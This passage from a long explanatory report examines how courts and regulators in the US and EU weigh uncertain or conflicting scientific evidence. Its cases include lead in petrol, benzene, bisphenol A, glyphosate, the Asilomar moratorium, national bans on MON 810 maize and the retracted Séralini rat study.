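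Paskalev also gives a reason for letting regulators apply a different standard of evidence from scientists. Scientists in doubt tend to assume that an effect does not exist until the evidence shows that it does. They may mention other possibilities, but they usually conclude only what is certain or probable. If a regulator can act only after a committee has found a risk, this reluctance to claim an effect prevents precaution from ever starting. SCAN, for example, concluded that Denmark's ban was unjustified because measurements were absent. Their absence is a scientific finding, but whether the ban was justified depends on how long Danes should accept the risk while somebody takes the measurements.

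### Lead in petrol

The main American precedent, *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA* (1976), concerned the wording of the Clean Air Act. The act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in petrol over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Lead manufacturers and refiners argued that the act required proof of actual harm. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four.

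The companies disputed how much airborne lead entered the body. They did not seriously dispute that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, that people can absorb it from the air, or that petrol engines produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. People also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint, so nobody could isolate the effect of car exhaust. In Judge Skelly Wright's example, 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from air pollution alone would do no harm, but another 30 from food would bring the total to a level at which symptoms of poisoning can appear.

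Firmer proof was hard to get. The suspected harm would follow a lifetime of exposure, and Americans had lived with emissions at the current level for 20 years at most. Everybody breathed the air, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Giving volunteers larger doses could have produced results sooner, but it would have risked poisoning them.

Wright concluded that when a statute is precautionary and the evidence is at the frontier of science, a court should not require step-by-step proof of cause and effect. The EPA could draw on trends, preliminary data, suspected relationships between facts and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The judges required the agency to make factual findings for decisions based on facts and to give adequate reasons for those based on predictions or policy.

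Ethyl, one of the manufacturers, argued as a fallback that harm must at least be probable. The court refused to require any particular probability, because a small chance of a grave harm can endanger people as much as a large chance of a lesser one. It cited a case in which a mining company was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. The evidence that swallowing the fibres causes cancer was inconclusive, but another appeals court had ruled that an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" was enough to order the company to stop. That court gave the company a reasonable time to do so because the danger was somewhat remote.

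The evidence a regulator needs also depends on the wording of the statute. Another section of the same Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to set national air quality standards only for pollutants with an "adverse effect", which Wright read as requiring actual harm. The same study could therefore be enough for one kind of rule but not another.

### Benzene in the workplace

Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court was less accommodating. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. Turkish shoemakers who worked in vapours of 150 to 650 parts per million developed it at about twice the normal rate. The evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was much thinner. OSHA did not think it needed such evidence, because its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen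 is safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed the rule, it asked for comments on whether the new limit was feasible, but not on whether exposure at 10 parts per million was dangerous.

The Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that OSHA must first find that a workplace presents a significant risk. The agency had avoided that step by presuming danger and leaving industry to disprove it. This resembles the objection to zero risk in the EU cases, where the judges also refused to treat a lack of proof of safety as evidence of danger.

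Stevens then explained how an agency could meet the requirement, but only two other justices joined that passage, so it is not a binding holding of the Court. He wrote that if the odds are one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. But if the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well act. Lucier's estimate of one cancer in a million women falls between these figures, a thousand times higher than the first and a thousand times lower than the second.

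Stevens required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, which is easier than showing that the harm itself is more likely than not. He denied that this was a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, approach scientific certainty or wait for deaths. Good grounds to think that the chance of death was around one in a thousand could be enough. An agency could also use cautious assumptions in interpreting the data, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. Scientists therefore need not agree that a chemical is dangerous at low doses, if a respectable group of them would extrapolate from high doses in the way the agency did.

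Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) objects that almost nothing in the statute supported a demand for quantification. If courts made the same demand in climate cases, agencies would have to choose between doing nothing and "pretending more certainty than they really feel about the numbers". Stevens's qualifications answer this objection only in part. An agency that expects a lawsuit will want a number, and that number may look firmer than the assumptions behind it. But without some finding about the size of the risk, OSHA's policy would have applied equally to a trace of benzene and to a dangerous dose. The opinion mentions an estimate that the lower limit would save two lives every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is about one death in 2,000 workers, a risk OSHA could have defended as significant if it had tried.

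### What US courts defer to now

In *Ethyl* the judges deferred to the EPA on both what the words "will endanger" meant and whether the evidence met that standard. The Supreme Court ended deference on the meaning of statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to decide that for themselves. Courts still uphold an agency's factual and technical judgments if they are reasonable and the agency has explained them. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about environmental reviews, the Supreme Court told lower courts to give such judgments substantial deference.

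In 2026, an American agency can still expect some latitude in interpreting incomplete data, but courts now decide for themselves how much evidence the law requires. The *Ethyl* ruling might survive this change, since Wright also relied on the ordinary meaning of "endanger" and on the rest of the Act. An agency with a vaguer statute is in a weaker position. It may persuade a court that its scientific assumptions are reasonable and still lose because the judges think the legislature wanted firmer evidence.

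### A hazard that has never occurred

All four of these rulings concerned harms that had some precedent. Doctors had seen lead poisoning, leukaemia in benzene workers and infections that resisted antibiotics. The disputes were about whether a smaller dose or a different route would lead to the same harm.

Suppose instead that biologists warn that an unreleased engineered microbe could spread through farmland and permanently destroy the soil's fertility. Only a release would fully test the warning, and nobody could undo a release. If "scientifically verified" meant that somebody had observed the harm, the EU's rule would exclude this warning and every other warning about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. The *Alpharma* wording and the *Ethyl* ruling are less restrictive, because data can support a theory about an event that has not happened.

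One way to apply them is to divide the warning into steps. Researchers can use sealed containers to test whether the microbe survives in ordinary soil, whether it displaces the bacteria already there and whether crops then fail. Records of related microbes may show how far it could travel. In the rat study, researchers tested one such step for virginiamycin, the transfer of resistance in a living animal, before any Danish patient had come to harm. If there is evidence for each step and the scientists have explained how the steps connect, the warning is uncertain but not conjectural. It is conjecture, even when it comes from an eminent scientist, if the only support for a crucial step is that nobody can rule it out.

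This method may miss interactions between steps that look harmless separately, and results from a pot of soil may not hold for a continent. At least one step, the jump to full scale, will always lack direct evidence. The benzene opinion would let the regulator fill that gap with a cautious assumption if a reputable body of scientists shares it. With a new technology, though, there may not yet be such a body, or its few members may all work on the technology.

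The developer's assurance that the microbe would die out in the wild has the same gap. When neither side can run the decisive test, the outcome depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The Supreme Court placed it on OSHA, which had to show a significant risk before it could tighten the limit. EU law places it on the company that wants to release a genetically modified organism. On the same evidence about the microbe, an American agency under a statute like OSHA's might have to allow the release, while a European agency could refuse it.

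## Chemicals: what happens when official expert bodies disagree

Checking an expert's qualifications and method does not help much when the experts on both sides work for government agencies. Each agency has competent scientists, a published procedure and a legal mandate, so each would count as a qualified and respected source. Such disagreements are fairly common in chemical regulation because the same substance can concern a food agency, a medicines agency, a chemicals agency and several national institutes. EU law has a procedure for these conflicts, but it does more to explain them than to resolve them.

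### Article 30

Article 30 of the EU's general food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), requires EFSA to watch for conflicts between its own opinions and those of bodies doing similar work. When it finds one, it must contact the other body, make sure both have the same information and try to resolve the disagreement. If they fail, the two must publish a joint report on the contested points and the uncertainties in the data. If the other body is an EU agency or scientific committee, EFSA also presents the report to the European Commission.

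An amendment that took effect in January 2026 requires the report to give the reasons for the disagreement, including differences of method. It also lets the Commission bring in the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) when EFSA and another EU body disagree about whether a substance meets the legal criteria for a hazardous chemical. Jutta Paulus, a member of the European Parliament, proposed a six-month deadline for joint reports (*Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*), but the final text has no deadline. It also has no rule on whose opinion prevails, so officials still have to choose between the two.

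Bisphenol A alone has led to three joint documents. In October 2011 the Commission asked EFSA whether two reports by ANSES, the French food and environmental health agency, gave it reason to revise its 2010 opinion. EFSA and ANSES agreed a joint report eight weeks later (EFSA, 2011). According to the trade publication FoodBev, EFSA's panel kept its view and explained that ANSES had only identified hazards, while EFSA had carried out a full risk assessment.

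EU food law defines a *hazard* as something with the potential to harm health. A *risk* depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. One agency can therefore find that a chemical can cause harm while another finds that people consume too little for it to matter, and both can be right. A joint report deals well with this kind of conflict. The other two documents date from 2023, when the agencies disagreed about the risk itself.

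### A limit 20,000 times lower

In 2016 the Commission asked EFSA to reassess bisphenol A, and EFSA's panel published the result in *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023). According to Agence Europe's *Dietary exposure to bisphenol A*, the panel fixed its method in advance, put it out for public comment and considered some 800 new studies. It set a tolerable daily intake of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, down from a temporary limit of 4,000 nanograms in 2015 and 50,000 nanograms at the time of the baby bottle decision. EFSA's own figures therefore span the whole 250,000-fold range of official limits.

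The new number came from an experiment in which researchers gave bisphenol A to pregnant and nursing mice and found a higher percentage of Th17 cells in the spleens of their offspring. These immune cells help fight fungal infections and take part in inflammation. The panel converted the mouse dose to a human equivalent of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram a day and divided it by 50. That factor is the product of 2.5 for remaining differences between mice and people, 10 for differences among people, and 2 because other effects might appear at still lower doses. The result, 0.16, rounds to 0.2. Lambré and colleagues found that intakes in every age group were roughly 100 to 1,000 times this limit.

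Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected the calculation and set its own limit at 200 nanograms. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) proposed no limit of its own but opposed replacing the 2015 one. The issue concerned the EMA because traces of bisphenol A can leach from packaging into medicines.

| Body | Daily limit (nanograms per kilogram) | When a biological change counts as harm | Studies used |
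|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA | 0.2 | The evidence as a whole links it to disease, even if no single study shows the full chain | Academic and standardised studies, graded under a protocol |
| BfR | 200 | It can predict ill health in people | Older and newer studies as well; key mouse study judged unfit for setting a number |
| EMA | None proposed | Direct evidence places it on the causal path to disease | Mainly standardised studies for new medicines; sound academic work as support |

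EFSA pointed out that Th17 cells are involved in psoriasis, asthma and other inflammatory diseases, and that drugs acting on the same signalling pathway work against some of them. The BfR replied that nobody knows whether the extra cells cause these diseases or only accompany them, and that drugs against Th17 cells have failed in trials for several. The mice with the extra cells were healthy. EFSA's case also depends on animal data. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* notes that EFSA did not rate any of the effects as likely on human data alone.

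The critics' best evidence was a large US government study in rats. Researchers dosed the animals from the womb until the age of two, tested for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no harm. The highest dose was 125 million times EFSA's new limit. EFSA answered that the study had not counted Th17 cells in mice. That is true, but if the extra cells led to disease in rats, so many tests should have detected some sign of it. If rats react differently from mice, EFSA needs a reason to think people react like mice.

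The BfR also objected to the key experiment. The mice lived in cages made of polycarbonate, the baby-bottle plastic, and ate feed that nobody had tested for bisphenol A. They probably took in more than the experimenters recorded, which would make the chemical look more potent than it is. EFSA had converted the mouse dose to a human one using blood measurements from one or two animals over one hour, although two other studies had followed enough animals for 24 hours and given clearly different results. According to the BfR, this choice alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low.

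Correcting for that would raise EFSA's limit to between 2 and 20 nanograms. EFSA's exposure figures imply intakes of roughly 20 to 200 nanograms, so most people would still be at or above the limit, and the health concern would remain. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether an increase in Th17 cells in a mouse's spleen should count as harm.

Scientists outside the agencies have defended EFSA partly by pointing to who funds research. *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies* (2024) points out that EFSA and the US Food and Drug Administration had previously relied on industry-funded studies run to standard laboratory protocols. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* similarly welcomes EFSA's use of independent research on early signs of chronic disease. Their argument is a good reason to consider academic studies, but it does not make a conversion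 factor based on one or two mice more reliable.

EFSA and the EMA met in November 2022 and could not agree. Their joint report attributes the disagreement to their different methods, definitions of harm and purposes. EFSA sets limits for a whole population over a lifetime, while the EMA weighs the risks and benefits of medicines. Those purposes could justify different limits for tinned soup and drip bags, but whether a change in a mouse's immune cells predicts disease in people is a question about biology, and the answer shouldn't depend on which law an agency applies.

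### Whose limit the Commission used

The European Commission followed EFSA in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024), its general ban on bisphenol A in food-contact materials. The preamble relies on EFSA's 2023 opinion and does not mention the BfR or the EMA. The Commission reasoned that even very small amounts passing from packaging into food could push people over EFSA's new intake limit. Laboratories could not reliably measure amounts that small, so the Commission could not have enforced a tighter limit on migration from packaging.

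A rough calculation shows how much the choice of agency mattered. EU packaging limits are conventionally calculated for a 60-kilogram person who eats a kilogram of packaged food a day. The old rule allowed 50 micrograms of bisphenol A per kilogram of food. The Commission would have had to cut this to 12 micrograms to keep that person within the BfR's limit, or to 0.012 micrograms to keep them within EFSA's. Under the regulation, test methods should be able to detect 1 microgram per kilogram. Inspectors could therefore have checked a stricter limit based on the BfR's figure, but one based on EFSA's would have been far below what those methods are expected to detect, which left little alternative to a ban.

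The Commission still made exceptions where it thought bisphenol A was hard to replace and exposure negligible. Manufacturers may use it in certain filtration membranes, which remove bacteria and other contaminants from food, and in the linings of tanks holding more than 1,000 litres. Companies had until July 2026 to stop putting most single-use packaging made with it on the market, and have until January 2028 for packaging used for preserved fruit, vegetables and fish.

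The Commission did not explain why it preferred EFSA, which is not surprising. Under the antibiotics rulings, it would have had to give scientific reasons only if it had departed from EFSA, its official adviser. It also did not need to count how many agencies took each side, and such a count might have gone against EFSA. But EFSA was also the most cautious of the three agencies, so this decision cannot show whether EFSA's mandate or its caution mattered more. The Commission had also taken the more cautious side in 2011, when it went further than EFSA's majority advised.

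### Glyphosate: can it cause cancer, and does it?

The warning about glyphosate, long the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, came instead from outside the regulatory agencies. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic". The EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people who use it as directed (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*). Regulators in the EU, Canada, Australia and Japan have reached similar conclusions.

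IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances. It grades the strength of the evidence, not the number of cancers to expect, so it places processed meat in the same top category as tobacco smoke, although smoking kills far more people. The EPA's conclusion is about risk, because it takes exposure into account by specifying use "as directed". IARC's monographs were of little help to the EU in the beef hormone dispute because they addressed hazard rather than risk.

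The difference between hazard and risk explains only part of the glyphosate dispute, though people often use it to explain the whole. In 2015 EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment, which despite its name also classifies hazards, decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen. The EU agencies therefore disagreed with IARC about the hazard itself. They also used partly different evidence. IARC used only publicly available studies, including some on commercial mixtures, while EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies supplied by companies.

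ECHA's answer mattered a great deal because, under EU pesticide law, a substance that the EU officially classifies as a known or presumed human carcinogen generally loses its approval unless exposure is negligible. A hazard finding from the right body can therefore be almost enough by itself to end a substance's approval. IARC's classification has no such legal effect in the EU.

When glyphosate's approval came up for renewal in 2023, EFSA reported gaps in the data but no "critical area of concern", its term for a problem affecting every proposed use. The campaign group PAN Europe complained that EFSA applied this term only to findings from studies that followed official guidance, which gave "near exclusivity to industry-sponsored data". The BfR and the EMA had made nearly the opposite criticism of EFSA's work on bisphenol A, saying it gave academic studies too much weight. The two reviews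 differed partly because of their procedures. A company that wants a pesticide approved must submit a file of standardised studies, whereas no application prompted the bisphenol A review, so EFSA gathered what studies it could find.

National governments voted twice on glyphosate in late 2023, and neither vote produced the required majority for or against. That left the decision to the Commission, which renewed the approval until December 2033. It again followed the EU's own agencies, which this time meant permitting the chemical.

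The bisphenol A regulation uses both kinds of finding. The Commission banned bisphenol A itself based on a risk assessment. For related chemicals, a hazard classification triggers the restriction. If the EU officially lists one as, for example, a likely carcinogen or toxic to reproduction, companies may not use it in food packaging without special authorisation, for which EFSA must give an opinion. Regulators therefore don't have to prove the risk of each substitute. In the benzene case, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar shortcut, OSHA's presumption about carcinogens.

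### Roundup in the American courts

IARC's view could also influence American court cases. The EPA has never required a cancer warning on Roundup, but people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma could sue its maker, Monsanto, under state law for failing to provide one. Juries heard the competing experts and decided for themselves. John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years, won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury.

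In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the basis of that verdict by seven votes to two. Federal law forbids states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026) explains that the majority treated the EPA-approved label as the federal requirement, so a state jury could not demand a warning that the EPA had decided against. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the real requirement was the law's general ban on misleading or inadequate labels, and that registering a product did not prove that its label complied.

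The Court ruled that the EPA's judgment controls the label, without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer. Durnell had argued that federal procedures could not keep up with new evidence without state lawsuits. The majority replied that manufacturers must report new information, the EPA can monitor products and citizens can petition the agency. All of these routes rely on the EPA, which is a weakness if the agency has misjudged the science.

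Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, has paid heavily anyway. It has faced about 200,000 claims and had already set aside $16 billion for them. On 20 November 2026, a Missouri judge approved a further settlement of up to $7.25 billion. Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on age, exposure and the severity of the illness. The settlement can still be appealed, according to Lieb. In October a jury sided with Bayer on claims of design defects, negligence and fraud, which do not depend on the label.

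The lawsuits also led Bayer to remove glyphosate from the Roundup it sells to American households, although no regulator had ordered it to. A warning that the EPA rejected still changed what people could buy, because enough juries might believe it. But lawsuits are an erratic way to change what companies sell. A Georgia jury awarded $2.1 billion while other juries awarded nothing, and the verdicts depended on individual illnesses and the company's conduct as well as on the state of the science.

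### Dissent inside the committees

An agency's scientists may disagree even when it issues a single official opinion. EFSA's panels decide by majority and must record minority opinions, which is how the Commission learned of the dissenter on bisphenol A in 2010. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, sets a fuller rule for ECHA's committees on risk assessment and socio-economic analysis, which must try to reach a consensus. If they cannot, the majority's position becomes the opinion, and the agency publishes the minority position and its grounds. Readers can see whether the dissenters doubted the data, the interpretation or the proposed classification.

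ECHA's Member State Committee, made up of national representatives, gives dissenting members more power. It decides whether a chemical belongs on the EU's list of substances of very high concern, the first step towards requiring special permission to use it. ECHA lists the substance if the committee agrees unanimously, but if even one member votes against, the decision passes to the Commission.

In 2014 Denmark proposed listing four phthalates, chemicals that soften plastics, because they disrupt human hormones. The committee agreed unanimously that the scientific evidence showed this, but split over whether the effects were of equivalent concern to those of other substances on the list. The four were already listed as toxic to reproduction, so members could accept all the science and still doubt that a second listing was justified. ECHA sent the Commission the majority and minority positions.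 The Commission sided with the majority in July 2017, after the minority had delayed the decision by two and a half years.

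## Genetically modified organisms: who may act against the central committee

The minority on phthalates had influence because of a voting rule, and such rules have mattered even more for genetically modified organisms (GMOs). In the dispute over MON 810, a maize that produces its own insecticide, the rules on who could act changed much more between 1999 and 2015 than the scientific disagreement did. Austria banned the crop in 1999 over risks that the EU's scientific advisers did not think justified a ban. A WTO panel ruled against the ban in 2006, but in 2009 other EU governments voted to let Austria keep it. Since 2015 Austria has been able to refuse the crop without claiming that it is dangerous.

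### The scientists' moratorium of 1974

The first people to restrict genetic engineering had no legal authority to do so. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried most about putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses, into bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, has close relatives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might carry the new genes into people, though nobody had seen this happen. The letter began a voluntary *moratorium*, a suspension of an activity until stated conditions are met. In 2014, by contrast, the US government paused some virus research by withholding funds.

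The scientists also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The organisers restricted attendance to get "the most frank and searching analysis of the potential risks", according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. They invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts on the hazards. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the news media. The organisers did not seek official representatives of governments or scientific agencies, and they had no category for laboratory technicians, people who lived near laboratories or the general public. One session dealt with ethical and legal concerns, but many of those voting hoped to do the experiments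 themselves.

On the last day the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. They disagreed about how large the risks were, and a few prominent biologists, including James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, opposed fixed rules. But the overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume under suitable containment. This meant both physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some participants started designing these in their free time at the meeting. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They did not discuss one section, which mainly concerned American institutions. The organisers left it out and attached their own outline of possible ways to monitor compliance.

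In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines for the laboratories it funded. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments until a panel of residents had reviewed them. The panel let the work proceed early in 1977 with some extra safeguards. Local residents had played no part at Asilomar, but the council had the power to give them a say over research in their city, and the panel reached much the same conclusion as the scientists.

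The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The scientists who wanted the restrictions lifted were also the ones who wanted to do the work, but the NIH did not have to rely only on their assurances, because researchers had by then tested some of the original fears. In one experiment, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

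### How an EU government can object

EFSA's GMO panel assesses the risks of each genetically modified crop that a company wants to grow or sell in the EU. The European Commission then drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it. To adopt or reject the draft, they need a qualified majority, now at least 55 percent of the states with at least 65 percent of the population. They have almost always failed to reach one on GM crops, as they did on glyphosate, and the Commission has then usually followed EFSA's advice. A government that opposed the product normally has to accept it.

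The main exception is the *safeguard measure*, a temporary national restriction on a product already authorised at a higher level. Under the EU's 2001 directive on releasing GMOs, a government could adopt one if new information, or a new assessment of existing information, gave it detailed grounds for thinking that the crop posed a risk. The Commission could then propose that the government lift the restriction, but the other governments also voted on that proposal.

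MON 810 maize contains a bacterial gene for a protein that kills corn borers, caterpillars that eat maize stems. The EU authorised it in 1998. Austria's concerns included harm to other insects and resistance in corn borers. In March 2009 the Commission asked the Council of ministers to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans on growing it. EFSA had found nothing in either country's evidence that justified a ban. Ministers from 22 of the 27 member states nevertheless voted against the Commission, so both bans stayed. Most of those 22 countries had no such ban, so their votes are hard to read as a judgment that Austria's scientists were right. Many governments disliked forcing a country to accept a crop it did not want.

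### The WTO ruling on national bans

A WTO panel had already ruled against Austria's ban. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the national safeguard measures and a wider EU moratorium. The EU had stopped approving new GM crops in 1999, after several governments said they would block approvals until stricter rules were in place. The panel in *EC – Biotech* (2006) found that the moratorium had caused undue delay, and ruled against all nine safeguard measures, which six countries had adopted. It did not decide whether GM crops are safe.

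The EU mainly defended the national bans as provisional measures, which the SPS Agreement allows when there is too little scientific evidence for a risk assessment. The panel rejected this defence. It concluded that there was enough evidence because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed each crop before it went on the market. The committees had also reviewed the national governments' objections and had not changed their conclusions.

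The bans therefore needed support from a risk assessment, like any other permanent measure. The panel found that none of the documents the six governments had supplied was a risk assessment. The EU's assessments could not support the bans either, because their conclusions were favourable. The hormones ruling allowed for divergent opinions, but this did not help the governments because they had mostly criticised others' assessments without completing their own.

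The panel's reasoning lets a central committee easily rule out provisional measures. Once the committee has completed an assessment, a national scientist who thinks it inadequate has to produce a rival one, even if the scientist's only objection is that the data do not allow one. The second hormones ruling eased this requirement in 2008. That might have helped Austria if its scientists had raised doubts serious enough to prevent an objective assessment.

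The EU's lawyers also had to defend national bans by casting doubt on the work of scientists who advised the EU itself. They invoked the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty that allows a country to refuse to import a living GMO even when the harm is scientifically uncertain. The panel declined to take the protocol into account because some WTO members, including the United States, had not joined it. A government could therefore cite scientific doubt to refuse an import under the protocol and still lose a trade case over that refusal.

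### Emergency measures in the EU's own courts

In 2008 France suspended the growing of MON 810, a maize developed by Monsanto, and Monsanto challenged the decision. In *Monsanto and Others* (2011), the Court of Justice of the EU held that France should have used the emergency clause in the 2003 regulation on GM food and feed, which by then covered MON 810. Under that clause, a government must first tell the Commission about the danger and may act on its own only if the Commission does not. It must also show, with new evidence from reliable scientific data, a significant risk that clearly endangers people, animals or the environment. The judges excluded purely hypothetical risks, much as the lower court had in the antibiotics cases.

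Italy tested the emergency clause in 2013, when it sent the Commission studies by two Italian research institutes and asked for urgent action against MON 810. The Commission saw no urgency, but it asked EFSA to examine the studies. Italy banned the crop in July without waiting for EFSA, which reported in September that it had found no new scientific evidence to support emergency measures. Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer in north-eastern Italy, had planted the maize anyway and faced prosecution.

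In *Fidenato* (2017), the court ruled that a government cannot take emergency measures against an authorised GM crop based on the precautionary principle alone. Remaining uncertainty is enough under the general food law, but the court required more here because EFSA had already fully assessed the crop before it went on the market. A government therefore has to show that a serious risk is evident. Since the Italian studies did not show this, the Commission had no duty to act on them, and Italy could not use them to act on its own.

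A doubt about insects therefore carries more weight before authorisation, when the company has to demonstrate safety, than afterwards, when the objecting government has to demonstrate danger. This shift in the burden of proof is reasonable if the first assessment was thorough, because it stops governments from reopening every decision by restating objections that EFSA has already answered. It works less well for harms that appear only after years of planting, because the first signs would probably be ambiguous and so unlikely to show an evident and serious risk.

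### Refusing a crop without disputing the risk

By the time of *Fidenato*, governments no longer needed to win this argument to restrict GM crops. Directive 2015/412 lets a member state ban or restrict growing a GM crop for reasons such as land use, agricultural policy, social and economic effects, or keeping GM material out of other products. The state's reasons must not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment. For example, Austria may ban GM maize on the grounds that it does not suit the country's small farms, but not on the grounds that EFSA has underestimated the danger to butterflies.

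A government can start by asking the company to exclude its territory from the authorisation. If the company refuses, the government can adopt a ban, which must be proportionate and must not discriminate between national and foreign products. In 2015, 17 countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wallonia, asked for exclusions that covered MON 810 maize, and Monsanto did not object. Farmers in Spain and Portugal have continued to grow it.

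The directive covers only cultivation. The Commission also proposed letting governments refuse authorised GM food and animal feed, but the European Parliament rejected this in October 2015. A country may therefore ban the growing of a GM maize variety while its farmers feed imported grain of that variety to their pigs. This makes more sense if the country mainly objects to a way of farming than if it is responding to a danger to health.

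The opt-out made the disputes more honest, because a government that disliked GM crops no longer had to find scientists willing to call them dangerous. But it did not help scientists who thought EFSA was wrong, because a country could ban the maize they worried about without anyone having to answer their argument.

### The Séralini rat study

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Eric Séralini and seven colleagues reported that rats developed large tumours and died early after eating another Monsanto maize, NK603, or drinking small amounts of the herbicide Roundup. NK603 tolerates Roundup, so farmers can spray the herbicide on the growing crop. The EU had authorised the maize for import on EFSA's advice. If the findings were right, they were the kind of new evidence the emergency clause required.

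*Long-term toxicity of a Roundup herbicide and a Roundup-tolerant genetically modified maize* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014) describes a two-year experiment on 200 rats, divided into ten groups, each with ten males and ten females. Three groups ate a diet containing 11, 22 or 33 percent GM maize, and three ate the same proportions of GM maize sprayed with Roundup in the field. Another three drank water with different doses of Roundup. The one control group ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. Monsanto's own study lasted 90 days.

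Females in the treated groups died two to three times as often as those in the control group. Five of the ten control females developed mammary tumours, compared with eight of the ten fed the largest share of unsprayed GM maize. If the maize had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about one time in six. The widest gap was in a group that drank Roundup, where all ten females had tumours. Chance would produce that result in any one group only about one time in 60, but the researchers had nine treated groups in which it could occur.

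The effects also did not increase steadily with the dose. Males on the lowest dose of Roundup had 11 liver abnormalities between them, while those on the highest had six. Séralini and colleagues suggested that Roundup disrupts hormones, an effect that can be stronger at low doses than at high ones. This is possible, but random variation in small groups would produce a similar pattern.

The Commission asked EFSA to review the paper, and expert bodies in six member states also examined it. EFSA's *Final review of the Séralini et al. (2012a) publication* (2012) concluded that the study was of "insufficient scientific quality for safety assessments". Ten rats of each sex were too few for conclusions about cancer, especially in a strain that often develops tumours without any treatment. One control group was not enough for nine treated groups, and the researchers had apparently taken no steps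 to prevent bias, such as hiding from observers which rats had received which diet. The paper also did not report how much the rats ate and drank. German experts and two French bodies re-analysed the tumour and death figures they could extract from the paper and found that these did not support its conclusions. EFSA had twice asked Séralini for clarifications, but he had not replied by the time it finished its review.

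Séralini and colleagues replied that they had designed a test of general toxicity, not of cancer, and that Monsanto had used the same strain and taken blood measurements from the same number of animals. Their point about the measurements is fair, and it also counts against Monsanto's study, since ten rats over 90 days are weak evidence that a food is safe to eat for life. But the paper became famous for the tumours, and the study was too small to detect cancer reliably, whatever it was designed to test.

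The journal announced in November 2013 that it would retract the paper. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Seralini GMO-rats paper to be retracted* (2013) reports that the journal had found no fraud but said the results "(while not incorrect) are inconclusive". This was an unusual reason for a retraction, because journals publish plenty of inconclusive work. The journal retracted the paper without the authors' consent, according to *Retracting Inconclusive Research* (2015). In *Strategic science translation in emerging science* (2022), Racovita and Spök report that the scholar Sheldon Krimsky objected, pointing out that journals had not retracted similar studies funded by Monsanto. Another journal republished the study with the raw data in June 2014, and its editor said that doing so implied no judgment of the content.

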